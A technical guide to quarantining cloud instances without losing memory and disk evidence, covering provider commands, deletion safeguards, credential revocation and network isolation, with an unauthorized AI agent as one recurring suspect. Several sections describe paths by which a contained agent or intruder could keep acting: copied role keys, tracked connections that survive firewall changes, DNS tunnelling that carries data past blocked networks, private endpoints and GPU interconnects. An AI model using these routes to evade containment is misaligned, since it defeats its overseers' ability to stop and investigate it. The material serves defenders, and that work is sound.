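# Quarantining a cloud instance while preserving memory and disk evidence

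## What a running cloud instance holds and what is lost when it stops

A cloud instance is a virtual machine that a customer rents from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure. Like an ordinary computer, it has processors, memory and disks, but the customer manages it entirely through the provider's website or programming interface. A security team can therefore end an instance with a single command if the team suspects it is running an intruder's tools or an AI system acting without authorization.

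Terminating an instance may destroy the only record of what the machine did. Nobody can reconnect to a terminated instance or recover it, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* (EC2 is the company's service for renting instances). Arnold (2016), in *Incident Response in Amazon EC2*, warns that a first responder's mistake can destroy important evidence and prompt the attacker to hide. Quarantine is more careful. Responders cut the instance off from networks and permissions but leave it running, copy what it holds, and then shut it down. How much evidence this preserves depends on where the machine stores it and how each of the provider's commands affects it.

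The tenant is the cloud provider's customer. The guest is the operating system inside the instance, and the host is the provider's physical machine beneath it. The hypervisor is the provider's software on the host that divides the hardware among instances and can pause or stop each of them. The tenant uses the control plane, a management interface, to create, change and delete instances, networks, disks and permissions. Control plane commands don't require logging in to the guest, so they work even when an intruder has taken the guest over.

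### What the instance holds, from most to least short-lived

1. Processor state. The registers and caches contain the values that the processor is handling at this instant, and they change constantly. Responders rarely get them except as a by-product of freezing the whole machine.
2. GPU memory. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip on which most large AI models run, has memory of its own. On a machine that serves a model, this memory holds the model weights, which are the numbers that a trained model consists of, along with the working data for requests in progress. It empties when the program using it exits.
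3. Main memory. Every running program and its data are here, as are the guest's own lists of processes and connections.
4. Network connections. The guest's record of an open session sits in main memory, but the session itself also depends on a machine elsewhere, whose owner can close it at any moment.
5. Local disks. These are drives attached to the host itself. They are fast, and their contents normally vanish when the instance stops.
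6. Network-attached disks. The provider keeps these in a separate storage system, so they outlast the instance's stay on any one host. The control plane can take a snapshot of them, a copy of the disk as it stood at one moment.
7. Logs already sent elsewhere. Krug, McCormack and colleagues, in *Hardening AWS Environments and Automating Incident Response for AWS Compromises*, put great weight on CloudTrail, the AWS service that records each control-plane call with its time, the identity behind it and the address it came from. AWS can also log the traffic to and from an instance's network interfaces, a feature that Thethi (2019), in *AWS Cloud*, lists among the tools to prepare before an incident. Deleting the instance does nothing to either kind of log.

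Investigators call this ranking the order of volatility. The standard reference for it is RFC 3227, *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), a best-practice document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. It advises collecting evidence from the more volatile to the less volatile. Its example starts with registers and cache, followed by memory and the system's process and routing tables, then temporary file systems, disks, remote logs, the physical configuration and archival media.

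The reasoning is about time. Copying anything takes a while, and meanwhile everything not yet copied keeps changing. An hour spent on the disk first is an hour in which programs exit and memory gets reused, whereas an hour spent on memory first usually costs much less on the disk. Copying a disk from inside the guest also pushes the disk's contents through main memory and overwrites part of what was there. (A snapshot through the control plane has no such side effect, so a cloud responder can start one while the memory capture is still running.)

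Brezinski and Killalea had in mind a 2002 machine with no GPU and with disks that kept their contents when the power went off. But stopping a cloud instance can wipe its local disks as thoroughly as its memory, so the disks also need to be saved before anyone shuts the instance down.

### What each command destroys

A reboot restarts the guest on the same host. A stop shuts the guest down and usually gives up its place on the host, so that it may start again later on different hardware. Hibernation writes main memory to disk before stopping. Termination deletes the instance. On AWS, the consequences are these:

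| | Reboot | Stop | Hibernate | Terminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor state and main memory | Gone | Gone | Saved to a file on the root disk | Gone |
| GPU memory | Treat as gone | Gone | No GPU families on AWS's supported list | Gone |
| Open network connections | Drop | Drop | Drop, but the saved memory still lists them | Drop |
| Local disks | Survive | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Network-attached root disk | Survives | Survives | Survives | Gone by default |
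| Other network-attached disks | Survive | Survive | Survive | Depends on each disk's setting |
| Logs already sent elsewhere | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The entries for main memory and disks come from AWS documentation. The entries for GPU memory, connections and outside logs follow from how these parts work, except for the hibernation limit, which comes from AWS's *Prerequisites for EC2 instance hibernation*.

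When an instance stops, hibernates or terminates, AWS cryptographically erases every block of its local disks, according to AWS's *Data persistence for Amazon EC2 instance store volumes*. The same data survives a power failure and is available after the reboot, so cutting power to the host would do less harm to this evidence than an orderly stop. Hibernation is also a poor choice, because it saves main memory but loses the local disks.

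An AI machine can lose many terabytes of local disk data when it stops. Google Cloud's eight-GPU A4 machine type has 32 local disks of 375 GiB each, or 12,000 GiB in total, and Google Cloud offers no way to snapshot them. Nebius, a GPU cloud company, attaches six local disks of 3.84 TB each to one of its eight-GPU configurations, about 23 TB in total, and the data is lost when the tenant stops or deletes the machine. Operators like to keep copies of model weights on such disks because the weights load quickly from them.

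When an instance is terminated, AWS deletes the root disk by default and preserves the others, according to its overview of instance states. AWS's *How instance termination works*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, says that a data disk the tenant attached at launch persists by default if it was attached through the console, but not if it was attached through the command line. Responders should therefore check the deletion setting on each disk rather than rely on the general rule.

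Google Cloud calls hibernation "suspension." It stores the guest's memory for up to 60 days and then discards it, and it cannot suspend an instance with a GPU attached, according to Google Cloud's *Suspend, stop, or reset Compute Engine instances*. The tenant can choose to preserve local disks when stopping or suspending an instance, though Google still labels that option a preview.

According to Microsoft's *Introduction to Azure managed disks*, most Azure instances have a temporary disk, which keeps its data through a standard reboot but may lose it when the instance stops, moves to another host or undergoes maintenance. Some Azure instances also keep the operating system's disk on local storage, and Microsoft does not copy that disk to its durable storage, so the "survives" entry in the root disk row is wrong for these instances.

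Hibernation is the only command that keeps main memory, and it is often unavailable. AWS tenants must enable it when they launch the instance, and a Linux instance must have less than 150 GiB of memory. Azure supports it on a few GPU machines. *Hibernation is now Generally Available on GPU VMs!* (timiadebisi, 2025) announced Microsoft's support for select sizes in two series, with graphics workstations as a leading use. Microsoft caps these sizes at 112 GB of main memory. Even where hibernation is available, it needs the guest's cooperation, which affects whether responders can use it to capture memory.

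A stop also gives the guest time to act before it shuts down. AWS sends a termination request to the guest as a power-button press, and the guest then closes its services and tries to run its shutdown scripts. Google Cloud normally allows up to 120 seconds for this, or 30 on its cheaper, interruptible instances. Brezinski and Killalea warn that an attacker may have altered those scripts to destroy evidence, and two minutes is enough time to delete files that would otherwise have survived on a network-attached disk. Google's reset command gives the guest no warning, but it wipes main memory.

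### What only memory shows

Krug and colleagues note that memory analysis can recover malware that an attacker deleted from the disk or never wrote there, commands typed into a shell, and programs hidden by a rootkit. A rootkit is software that alters the operating system so that its own files and processes don't appear in listings. In code injection, another common case, an attacker inserts instructions into a legitimate program while it runs. The program's file on disk remains clean, so someone who examines only the disk snapshot will find nothing wrong with it.

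Decryption keys can also be lost when an instance stops. Azure tenants, for instance, can have the guest encrypt its own disks with BitLocker on Windows or DM-Crypt on Linux. The guest ordinarily keeps the key in main memory while such a disk is in use. A tenant who set up the encryption should have another copy of the key in a vault, but an intruder who created an encrypted volume to hide stolen files has no reason to leave a copy. Once the machine stops, the snapshot of that volume may be permanently unreadable.

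Memory also shows which remote machines the instance had open sessions with and which process was using each connection, and it may contain the passwords or access tokens in use. Traffic logs can confirm that a connection existed, but they don't identify the program behind it.

If the instance runs an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer), the most valuable content of memory may be the agent's working context. This is plain text that includes its current instructions, the messages it has received, the output of its recent commands and any plan it has written down. Some operators log all of it, in which case memory adds little. If nobody logged it, memory may hold the only copy. Without that copy, investigators can see, for example, that the agent deleted a directory, but not what instruction preceded the deletion.

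Investigators still need the disk, because a memory capture records only one moment, and a program that finished yesterday may have left no trace in it. Krug and colleagues say that without disk evidence it may be impossible to determine what an attacker did after getting in. The disk can also hold parts of memory, which the guest moves to a swap file when memory runs short. Azure's temporary disk is meant for such files, so stopping the instance may lose those parts too.

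### The model's machine and the agent's machine

"The machine the AI was running on" can mean the machine that runs the model or the one that runs its commands. A model only receives and produces text. A controlling program, which developers call a harness, sends the model its instructions, runs any command in the reply, and sends the output back for the next round. The model runs on a machine with GPUs, while the commands usually run on a different and much cheaper one.

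The agent's machine holds evidence of what the agent did, including the files it created or changed, the programs it downloaded, the processes it left running, its connections to other systems and any credentials it collected. The model's machine holds the weights, which investigators can use to establish which model produced the replies and whether someone had modified it. It may also have logs of requests and replies, and its GPU memory contains the working data for replies still in progress. The harness can run on either machine or on a third. The main memory of the machine running the harness is the best place to look for the working context in readable form.

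A model's size helps responders tell the machine running it from the agent's machine. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, so an agent's machine with 16 GB of memory and no GPU isn't running it. This test works only for large models, because a model with eight billion weights stored at half a byte each needs about 4 GB and can run on an ordinary instance. An agent might also have copied weights onto its machine's disk without running them, so responders should still search there.

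If responders shut down only the agent's machine, the model can keep issuing commands through another one. If they shut down only the model's machine, the agent gets no further instructions, but a program it has already started in the background keeps running. The model's machine often serves many users at once, so capturing its memory also collects requests from people not involved in the incident. Brezinski and Killalea ask collectors to keep such information from anyone who would not normally have access to it.

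### Who can act

The tenant can log in to the guest and run programs there, which has long been the usual way to capture main memory. Krug and colleagues released a tool that loads a module into the guest's operating system and sends the memory out over an encrypted connection. But an intruder may control the same operating system, and Brezinski and Killalea caution that even trusted tools may then give an incomplete picture.

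A tenant can use the control plane to change network rules, take snapshots and stop the machine, whatever state the guest is in, but generally cannot read the instance's memory this way. Krug and colleagues wrote in 2016 that AWS did not offer the full memory snapshots available for other virtual machines. The provider can pause an instance and read its memory through the hypervisor, unless the processor encrypts that memory against the provider too. A tenant generally has to ask the provider to do this.

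In an AI incident, the agent and the model may run on machines controlled by different organizations. If a company runs an agent on its own AWS instance and uses a model through an AI developer's API, the company can preserve the record of the agent's actions but must ask the developer for the model's weights and the model server's logs.

The suspect software can also shut the machine down if it has sufficient rights inside the guest. By default, AWS treats a shutdown from inside the guest as a stop, which erases memory and local disks. If the root disk is itself a local disk, the shutdown terminates the instance.

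## Keeping the instance from being deleted and revoking its credentials

Many cloud instances belong to a group whose size the tenant sets and the provider maintains by adding, removing and replacing instances. AWS calls this an Auto Scaling group, Azure a virtual machine scale set, and Google Cloud a managed instance group. If an instance fails its health checks, the provider can delete it and start a new one. A healthy instance may fail those checks once responders cut it off from the network, so they should protect it from deletion first. They should also revoke its credentials, because an intruder who has copied them can use them from another machine.

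### How isolation can trigger deletion

The risk of deletion depends on which health checks the Auto Scaling group uses. By default, AWS checks only the instance and its hardware, according to AWS's *About the health checks for your Auto Scaling group*. These checks include sending a low-level address resolution protocol (ARP) request to the instance's network interface, according to AWS's *Status checks for Amazon EC2 instances*. Firewall rules on an AWS instance filter ordinary internet traffic, not ARP, so an instance with only the default checks will probably still pass after responders change its firewall.

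A tenant can also set the Auto Scaling group to use health checks from a load balancer, which distributes incoming requests among the instances. An isolated instance cannot respond to the load balancer, so AWS replaces it after the next periodic health check.

AWS has since added a check that sends a web request to the application itself. Lavhate (2026), in *Amazon EC2 Application Status Checks*, notes that an instance can pass the standard checks even when its application has been down for twenty minutes. The new check runs every 60 seconds and by default fails an instance after two missed responses in a row. According to AWS's *Application status checks*, Auto Scaling then terminates and replaces the instance, with no extra configuration needed on the group. Responders who block all incoming traffic could therefore have about two minutes before AWS marks the machine as faulty. They can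 suppress this check on a single instance, but removing the instance from its group keeps Auto Scaling from terminating it over any failed check.

### Taking the instance out of its group

AWS offers two ways to keep an Auto Scaling group from deleting the instance, and the instance keeps running in both. In standby, the instance stays in the group but AWS stops checking its health, according to AWS's *Temporarily remove instances from your Auto Scaling group*. If responders detach the instance instead, the group no longer controls it. Both methods also remove the instance from the load balancer, which by default may wait up to 300 seconds for requests in progress to finish.

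AWS recommends standby for an instance that will return to the same Auto Scaling group. A suspect instance shouldn't return, so detaching it is usually better for a quarantine. Responders should choose between the two at the start, because AWS's *Detach or attach instances from your Auto Scaling group* warns that detaching an instance already in standby may cause other instances to terminate unexpectedly.

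AWS launches a replacement in both cases unless the tenant lowers the group's target size at the same time. That is useful for an ordinary website, but if the suspect program is part of the image the group uses to start its machines, the replacement will run it too. In that case, responders should lower the target size, and also the minimum size if the target would fall below it.

Tenants can also suspend health checks and replacement, but this affects every instance in the group, according to AWS re:Post, the company's support site. A narrower setting, scale-in protection, stops AWS from removing an instance when it shrinks the group, but not when it considers the instance unhealthy.

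AWS says its automated runbook, ContainEC2Instance, puts the instance in standby and adjusts the Auto Scaling group's minimum size before changing the firewall. The sample workflow in Cianella and Fan's *EC2 Instance Isolation* turns on termination protection, changes the firewall and then detaches the instance from the group. The runbook's order is safer because a failed detachment would leave the isolated instance in the group, and termination protection doesn't stop Auto Scaling from terminating it. But the runbook's listed steps don't include turning on termination protection or changing credentials, so responders need to add both.

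### What termination protection leaves uncovered

Termination protection makes AWS refuse requests to delete the instance through the console or API. It is off by default, but tenants can turn it on while the instance is running. A related setting, stop protection, blocks both stop requests and deletion, according to AWS's *Enable stop protection for your EC2 instances*. Stop protection is the better choice here because stopping the instance erases its memory, but it isn't available if the root disk is local.

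These settings guard against mistakes. Anyone with permission to change them can turn them off, including an intruder using the instance's own credentials. AWS's *Change instance termination protection* also lists several events that termination protection doesn't prevent, and stop protection has much the same gaps:

- Auto Scaling can still delete the instance.
- A shutdown from inside the guest still goes through, and AWS deletes the instance if the tenant has set such a shutdown to count as termination. Responders can change the setting to "stop" while the machine runs, which at least saves the network-attached disks.
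- AWS can stop or terminate the instance at a scheduled time, for example because the host needs maintenance. Responders should look up any scheduled event and finish copying before it.
- Neither protection is available for Spot Instances, which AWS rents at a discount from spare capacity and can reclaim, normally with two minutes' notice. Nothing reliably prevents this, so responders should collect the most volatile evidence from such a machine without delay.

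As a fallback, responders should turn off the delete-on-termination setting of every network-attached disk.

Azure and Google Cloud have similar controls:

| Risk | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group replaces the instance | Detach it or put it in standby | Protect it from scale-set actions | "Abandon" it, which removes it from the group without deleting it |
| Load balancer checks fail | Detaching or standby removes it from the load balancer | Remove it from the load balancer's backend pool | Abandoning it removes it if the group is the load balancer's backend |
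| Someone issues a delete command | Termination or stop protection | A delete lock | Deletion protection |
| A program in the guest shuts it down | Set shutdown behavior to "stop" | Stops the instance without deleting it | Stops the instance without deleting it |
| Disks disappear with the instance | Turn off delete-on-termination | Set each disk to "detach" | Turn off auto-delete |
| The provider reclaims a discount instance | No protection | A "deallocate" policy keeps network-attached disks | A "stop" policy keeps network-attached disks |
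| The host needs maintenance | Check scheduled events and reschedule where AWS allows it | Check scheduled events and any maintenance settings | Most instances move to another host while running, but GPU instances generally stop |

An Azure delete lock or Google's deletion protection still lets someone stop the instance. Providers revise these settings often, so a team writing its procedure should check each one against current documentation and test it on a spare machine.

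### Containers and Kubernetes

An instance may also run containers, which are packaged programs that share the instance's operating system. Kubernetes distributes containers across a cluster of machines, called nodes, and moves them when a node fails.

If a quarantined node loses contact with the cluster, Kubernetes by default waits about five minutes, then marks the node's containers for deletion and starts replacements elsewhere. The original containers usually keep running because the disconnected node cannot receive the deletion order. But if responders later reconnect the node to collect evidence, it receives the order and deletes the containers. A managed Kubernetes service may also repair an unresponsive node by rebooting it or replacing the whole instance.

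Responders should turn off automatic repair for the node and take its instance out of any autoscaling group. They can "cordon" the node, which stops Kubernetes from placing new work there, but they shouldn't "drain" it, because draining evicts the containers already on it. They can also change the labels that identify a suspect container as part of an application, so that Kubernetes starts a replacement but leaves the original alone. Saving a large memory capture to the node's own disk is also risky because Kubernetes may evict containers when a node runs short of disk space.

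### Keys that work from any machine

On AWS, programs on an instance usually get their permissions from a role, a set of permissions that a program or person can take on temporarily. The tenant attaches a role to the instance, and programs fetch the role's temporary keys from a local address called the metadata service. AWS supplies new keys at least five minutes before the old ones expire, according to its *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*.

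AWS accepts an instance's keys from any machine unless the tenant has restricted where they work. An intruder or an AI agent that has copied the keys elsewhere can keep reading storage, starting instances or deleting snapshots after responders have isolated the instance.

Copied keys can remain valid for hours. The keys that AWS gives to an instance often last around six hours, and the exact expiry time comes with them. A session that someone requests for a role lasts one hour by default, or up to 12 if the tenant allows it, but that limit doesn't apply to the instance's keys, according to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*. An intruder may also have used the instance's role to take on a second role. AWS limits each of these sessions to one hour, but revoking the first role's sessions doesn't end them. Responders should look in CloudTrail for requests to take on a second role and revoke that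 role's sessions too.

### How session revocation works

AWS cannot recall a key that it has issued, but it can refuse every request made with that key. ContainIAMPrincipal, another AWS runbook, does this for a role. The responder enters the role's name, selects "Contain" and names a storage location for a backup. According to AWS re:Post's *Support Automation Workflow (SAW) Runbook*, the runbook then checks that the storage location isn't public, records the role's configuration, attaches a policy that denies access to older sessions, and reports the result. The responder must also set the "DryRun" option to false, because it is true by default and the runbook then only lists the changes it would have made.

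The policy denies every action attempted with a key that AWS issued before a cut-off time. Keys issued after the cut-off work normally. When a responder revokes sessions through the AWS console, the cut-off is set about 30 seconds in the future, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*. This allows time for the policy to spread through AWS's systems.

Revoking a role's sessions blocks only keys issued before the revocation, which is a problem if the suspect instance still has the role. If responders revoke the sessions at 14:00, AWS might give the instance new, working keys at 14:03. An intruder who copied those keys could use them until they expire, even if responders removed the role at 14:05. Responders should instead start by replacing the instance profile, the container through which AWS attaches a role to an instance. They should then confirm that the metadata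 service no longer supplies keys for the old role before revoking that role's sessions. AWS advises against removing the role from the existing profile because that change can take up to an hour.

Revocation also cuts off every other user of the role until they get new keys. To avoid this, an AWS policy can use conditions to deny only particular sessions. AWS normally uses an instance's ID as its session name, so the policy can deny the suspect instance's old and new keys without affecting other users of the role.

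For a role, the steps AWS lists for ContainIAMPrincipal change only permissions. The instance can still connect to other machines, even though AWS describes ContainIAMPrincipal as isolating an identity "from all network activities."

Revoking a role's sessions doesn't disable a user's long-term AWS keys, or passwords and keys for outside services. Responders must disable the AWS keys separately, which they can do by running ContainIAMPrincipal on the user. An AI agent's machine might hold a key for a code repository or a model developer's API, which only the organization that issued it can revoke.

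Access tokens for an instance's identity can last about a day on Azure and usually last an hour on Google Cloud. Responders can limit them before they expire by removing the identity's permissions or, on Google Cloud, by disabling the service account that the instance uses as its identity.

### A replacement role for collecting evidence

Revoking the role can also disable the tool that responders need to capture memory. AWS Systems Manager lets them run commands inside an instance through a management program called an agent. The agent needs permission to contact AWS, which tenants commonly provide by adding the AWS policy AmazonSSMManagedInstanceCore to the instance's role, as AWS re:Post's *Using SAW to diagnose common issues in your AWS environment* instructs. If responders block that role, the agent may lose its connection. If they left the role in place, the agent would reconnect when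 its keys refresh, but the intruder would also regain access.

Responders can resolve this with a replacement role that permits only evidence collection. AWS allows one attached role per instance, so the new role must contain everything the collection needs:

- Permission for the management agent to receive commands and return results.
- Permission to upload files to one evidence store, but not to list, read or delete anything there.
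- Permission to use an encryption key, if the evidence store requires one for uploads.

The suspect software can fetch the new role's keys just as it fetched the old ones, so the role should have only permissions that would do no harm if the software used them. AmazonSSMManagedInstanceCore is too broad because it also lets the instance read Systems Manager's stored parameters, where some tenants keep passwords. A custom policy can omit that permission. Responders can avoid giving the role upload permission by using their own machine to create a presigned URL that allows an upload to one named file for a limited time. An intruder who finds the URL could still upload false evidence, so responders should record the size and hash (a digital fingerprint) of each file as they collect it.

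The team should create and test this role before an incident. During an incident, it should attach the role, send the agent a harmless command, check in CloudTrail that the agent is using the new role, and then revoke the old one. If someone is using the stolen keys, the team should revoke them immediately and repair the agent afterward, even if that delays the memory capture.

Some AWS tenants use Default Host Management Configuration, which gives the agent a separate role. The agent may keep working after responders revoke the instance's own role, but a team should test this in advance. The feature relies on an identity that AWS gives every instance. No policy can restrict that identity's keys, although only a few AWS services accept them.

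The swap is harder on Google Cloud, where changing an instance's service account normally requires stopping the instance, which erases its memory. Responders there should leave the account attached and reduce its permissions to those needed for collection. Any other machines that share the account lose the same permissions, which is a good reason to give high-risk instances their own accounts. Azure tenants can change an instance's identity while it runs, and Azure's agent for running commands doesn't depend on that identity.

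## Cutting the network while the machine keeps running

Once the instance is safe from deletion and its old keys no longer work, responders can cut it off from the network. They should do this through the control plane, because an intruder with administrator rights can switch off the guest's own firewall. The main difficulty is that a new firewall rule usually blocks only new connections, so a session that an intruder opened earlier can stay open after the change, sometimes for days.

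### Where responders can cut the connection

Responders can block traffic at four places outside the guest. Software inside the guest can't remove these blocks unless it has control plane credentials.

| Method | How fast it acts | Open connections | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall rules on the virtual network card | Usually within seconds | Many continue | Nothing, if no other machine shares the rules |
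| Subnet rules (AWS) | Usually within seconds | Those that cross the subnet's boundary end | Every machine in the subnet |
| Routing changes | Usually within seconds | Those that need the removed route end | Every subnet that uses the same routes |
| The provider disconnects the virtual network card | As fast as the provider responds | All those on that card end | Evidence collection over the network |

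Firewall rules on the network card are the usual first choice because they can target a single machine. AWS calls a set of these rules a security group, and Azure calls it a network security group. Google Cloud applies firewall rules to chosen instances and enforces them regardless of the guest's operating system and configuration, according to its *VPC firewall rules*. Changes can take a little longer to take effect on Azure than on the others, and a Microsoft employee replying to Pasmans in *NSG Rule time to be effective* advised allowing 30 seconds.

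Responders should attach a dedicated security group rather than edit the existing one, since an edit affects every machine in that group. They must also remove the old groups, because AWS combines the rules of all the groups on an instance, according to AWS's *Security group rules*.

A newly created set of rules doesn't isolate anything on any of the three clouds:

- A new AWS security group allows all outbound traffic until the tenant deletes that rule.
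- A new Azure group allows outbound internet traffic and all traffic within the tenant's virtual network. Microsoft doesn't let tenants delete these default rules, so responders must add "deny" rules with a higher priority.
- Google Cloud allows outbound traffic unless a rule denies it. Each rule covers one direction and one version of the internet protocol, so a network that uses both IPv4 and IPv6 needs four "deny" rules.

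The next option on AWS is a network access control list (ACL), which filters traffic entering and leaving a subnet, a section of the tenant's network. It ends open connections but doesn't filter traffic between machines in the same subnet. Its rules can specify only the remote address, so responders can't use it to block all traffic for just one machine in the subnet. If traffic logs show which address the intruder is using, responders can block that address alone and leave the other machines mostly undisturbed.

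Responders can also remove every route to the internet. *How to isolate an EC2 instance?*, an answer on AWS's support site, suggests this but warns that it is a "big hammer." AWS still keeps a local route between machines in the same virtual network, so an intruder could move from the suspect instance to its neighbors.

Finally, the provider can disconnect the virtual network card at the hypervisor, which makes the card look unplugged to the guest. Tenants of large public clouds generally have to ask the provider to do this. An organization that runs its own hypervisor can often do it with one command. This cuts the network more completely than the other three methods, but it suits an investigation only if someone can then copy the memory through the hypervisor.

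### Why open connections survive

Most cloud firewalls are stateful, meaning that they keep a table of open connections, a practice called connection tracking. The firewall checks each new connection against its rules and, if they allow it, adds an entry with the addresses and ports at both ends. Later packets that match the entry pass in either direction, so tenants don't have to write separate rules for replies. But if a responder deletes the rule that allowed a connection, the entry stays in the table and the packets keep passing.

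AWS removes an entry only after the connection has been idle for a set time. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking*, the default for an established TCP connection (the kind that web and remote login sessions use) is 350 seconds on most of its newest machines and 432,000 seconds, or five days, on all others, including the recent P6e-GB200 AI servers. Tenants can set the limit as low as 60 seconds, but a program that sends a packet every 30 seconds can still keep its connection open indefinitely because each packet resets the idle timer.

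However, AWS doesn't track a connection if the rules allow that traffic from any address and allow replies to any address and port. Untracked connections end as soon as a responder removes the rule that allows them.

Suppose a web server accepts web traffic from anywhere, accepts remote logins from one office address, and allows all outbound traffic. When responders isolate it, visitors' direct web connections drop immediately because AWS wasn't tracking them. An administrator's remote session from the office stays open because the rule allowing it named a single address, so AWS was tracking it.

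An intruder's connection often starts from inside the instance, since firewalls tend to restrict outbound traffic less. On this web server, replies to such a connection arrive at a port that no inbound rule opens to everyone, so AWS tracks the connection and it survives the change. An AI agent's connections to its model or to other services also usually start from inside, so the change may leave open the connections that responders most want to end.

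### AWS's allow-all method

Some AWS guidance recommends opening the firewall before closing it, to try to end existing connections. The answer in *How to isolate an EC2 instance?* tells responders to create a security group that allows all traffic in both directions, make it the instance's only security group, and then delete both rules. In theory, the open rules make every existing connection untracked, so deleting them ends those connections.

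AWS's current documentation doesn't establish that this works. Its explanation of connection tracking covers which connections AWS leaves untracked, but not whether a tracked connection can become untracked when the rules change. AWS does state that changing a rule doesn't immediately interrupt tracked connections.

Other AWS guidance is inconsistent about this method. AWS's *Remediating a potentially compromised Amazon EC2 instance* tells responders to make sure the isolation group has no rule open to all addresses, and warns that changing groups won't terminate tracked connections. *Source containment*, part of AWS's incident response guidance, repeats the warning. But an AWS runbook for isolating instances uses an allow-all group.

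Opening the rules can't make every connection untracked, because AWS always tracks connections that pass through certain services. One of these is the NAT gateway, which many tenants use to let servers without a public address reach the internet.

Opening the firewall also briefly lets any machine with a route to the instance connect to it, including one that the intruder controls elsewhere in the tenant's network. A team that wants to use the method should first test it on a spare instance with the same network setup and a live outbound connection.

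A network ACL is more dependable for a connection that leaves the subnet. If the traffic passes through AWS Network Firewall, a separate product that inspects traffic between networks, responders can also make that firewall stop tracking selected connections, so that it checks their next packets against the current rules. AWS's *Using flow flush operations in Network Firewall* explains that responders can select connections by address, port and age, which lets them target one instance. The tenant should review the firewall's "stream exception policy" first, because it determines how the firewall treats packets from the middle of a connection it no longer tracks.

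AWS's *Securing compromised EC2 instances implicated in abuse reports* advises tenants who want full containment to consider stopping the instance, which would end its connections but also erase its memory.

### Open connections on Azure and Google Cloud

On Azure, removing a rule doesn't interrupt existing connections, according to Microsoft's overview of network security groups. Microsoft's *NetworkSecurityGroupPropertiesFormat interface* describes an API setting, flushConnection, that makes Azure recheck existing connections against the rules when a tenant turns it on and after each later rule change. The overview doesn't mention the setting, so a team should confirm that it works in its own region before relying on it. The setting applies to a whole security group, which is another reason to give the suspect instance its own group.

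Google Cloud also applies new "deny" rules only to new connections. It keeps tracking a connection as long as one packet passes every ten minutes, and tenants can't write a rule that blocks replies on a tracked connection. Responders can remove the running instance's external address, which should break internet connections made through it. Connections to other machines on the internal network don't depend on that address.

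Huawei Cloud works differently. When a tenant adds an instance to a security group, Huawei Cloud clears the tracking entries for the instance's inbound connections and checks those connections again, according to its *Does a New Security Group Rule or Network ACL Rule Take Effect*. It doesn't do this for outbound connections, so an intruder's outbound session may still continue.

### Paths that firewall rules can miss

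Cloud providers run a domain name system (DNS) resolver, a server that looks up the numerical addresses for names such as example.com on behalf of their tenants' machines. Ordinary firewall rules often don't cover traffic to this resolver, which forwards queries to other DNS servers on the internet. An intruder who owns a domain can hide stolen data in a name that the instance looks up. The resolver passes the query to the intruder's DNS server, which can put a command in its answer, so the two can communicate without the instance contacting the intruder directly. Check Point, a security company, reported in 2026 that DNS remained open in a sandbox whose web access was blocked.

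An intruder can hide around 140 bytes of data in a single lookup, enough for a password. AWS limits each network card to 1,024 packets per second to its resolver, which caps this channel at roughly 12 GB per day. At that rate, a 140 GB set of model weights would take more than eleven days to copy out.

AWS security groups and network ACLs don't block traffic to AWS's own DNS resolver. A separate service, DNS Firewall, can block chosen names or allow only listed ones, but it applies to a whole virtual network, so blocking every name would disrupt every machine there. Azure's resolver is also exempt by default, but responders can block it for one instance with a "deny" rule that names the service tag AzurePlatformDNS (a service tag is a label for one of Azure's own services).

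On Google Cloud, DNS comes from the metadata server, which firewall rules can't block. Tenants can use Google's DNS settings to change how the server answers DNS queries for a whole network.

The metadata service doesn't provide internet access, but it can give the suspect software new credentials. AWS tenants can turn it off on a running instance, and Azure tenants can block it with the AzurePlatformIMDS tag. Either step may disconnect the management agent that responders need, so on AWS it's usually better to leave the service on and give the instance only the restricted evidence-collection role.

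Private service endpoints are a third gap. They connect the tenant's network to a provider's services, such as file storage, without using the internet, so removing the internet route doesn't close them. AWS also tracks every connection through one common type of endpoint, which means an upload already in progress may continue after responders change the security group.

A storage endpoint might also reach other customers' storage. Cybersecurity News (2026), reporting on AWS guidance, notes that without a policy on the endpoint, a compromised identity can move files to an attacker's account in seconds. Restricting the instance's role isn't enough, because an intruder can bring keys for their own account. Responders need to restrict the endpoint itself to the storage the investigation uses.

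Responders should also check for additional network cards, which may number in the dozens on large GPU machines. AWS attaches security groups to each card separately, so isolating the main one can leave another connected.

Servers that run or train one large model together often exchange data over dedicated high-speed links, such as InfiniBand or Nvidia's NVLink. These links can let one machine read or write another's memory without involving either operating system. The tenant's firewall rules may not cover them, depending on the provider and the machine type, so a team needs to find out from its provider, in writing, before an incident. Without a written answer, the team should assume that the links stay open, and it should quarantine all the connected servers together.

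Cutting these links can also destroy evidence. If a model is spread over several servers and one becomes unreachable, the program running the model may wait a few minutes and then exit, which empties the GPU memory on every server. Responders who need that memory may prefer to isolate the servers as a group and keep the links between them.

### Two AWS runbooks compared

AWS provides two automated runbooks for isolating an instance, QuarantineEC2Instance and ContainEC2Instance. Their steps, in the order AWS lists them, are these:

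| Step | QuarantineEC2Instance | ContainEC2Instance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collects the instance's details | Checks the inputs, the instance and the storage for the backup |
| 2 | Checks that the instance isn't in an Auto Scaling group | Puts the instance in standby if it is in a group |
| 3 | Takes a snapshot of the root disk | Saves the old firewall settings |
| 4 | Waits for the snapshot to finish | Attaches a temporary allow-all security group |
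| 5 | Attaches the isolation group | Replaces the allow-all group with a containment group |
| 6 | | Makes an image of the instance, if the responder asked for one |

QuarantineEC2Instance keeps the instance online until the snapshot is complete. The first snapshot of a large disk can take hours, during which the intruder can keep working. Taking the snapshot before isolation makes little sense in an emergency, because AWS can take the same snapshot afterward. AWS also lists a snapshot of only the root disk, so responders have to copy any other disks themselves.

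The runbook may also fail on an instance with several network cards. The permissions AWS lists for it include changing an instance's security groups but not an individual card's, and AWS warns that the instance-level command can return an error if the instance has more than one card. ContainEC2Instance changes the security groups on the cards themselves.

ContainEC2Instance is the better starting point for most teams. It isolates the instance without waiting for a disk copy and saves the old settings in a file, so a responder can later run the runbook in "Restore" mode. AWS cautions that restoration can fail and leave the instance in an inconsistent state, in which case the runbook gives instructions for restoring it by hand. QuarantineEC2Instance has no restore mode, but its output lists the security groups it revoked, so someone can reattach them.

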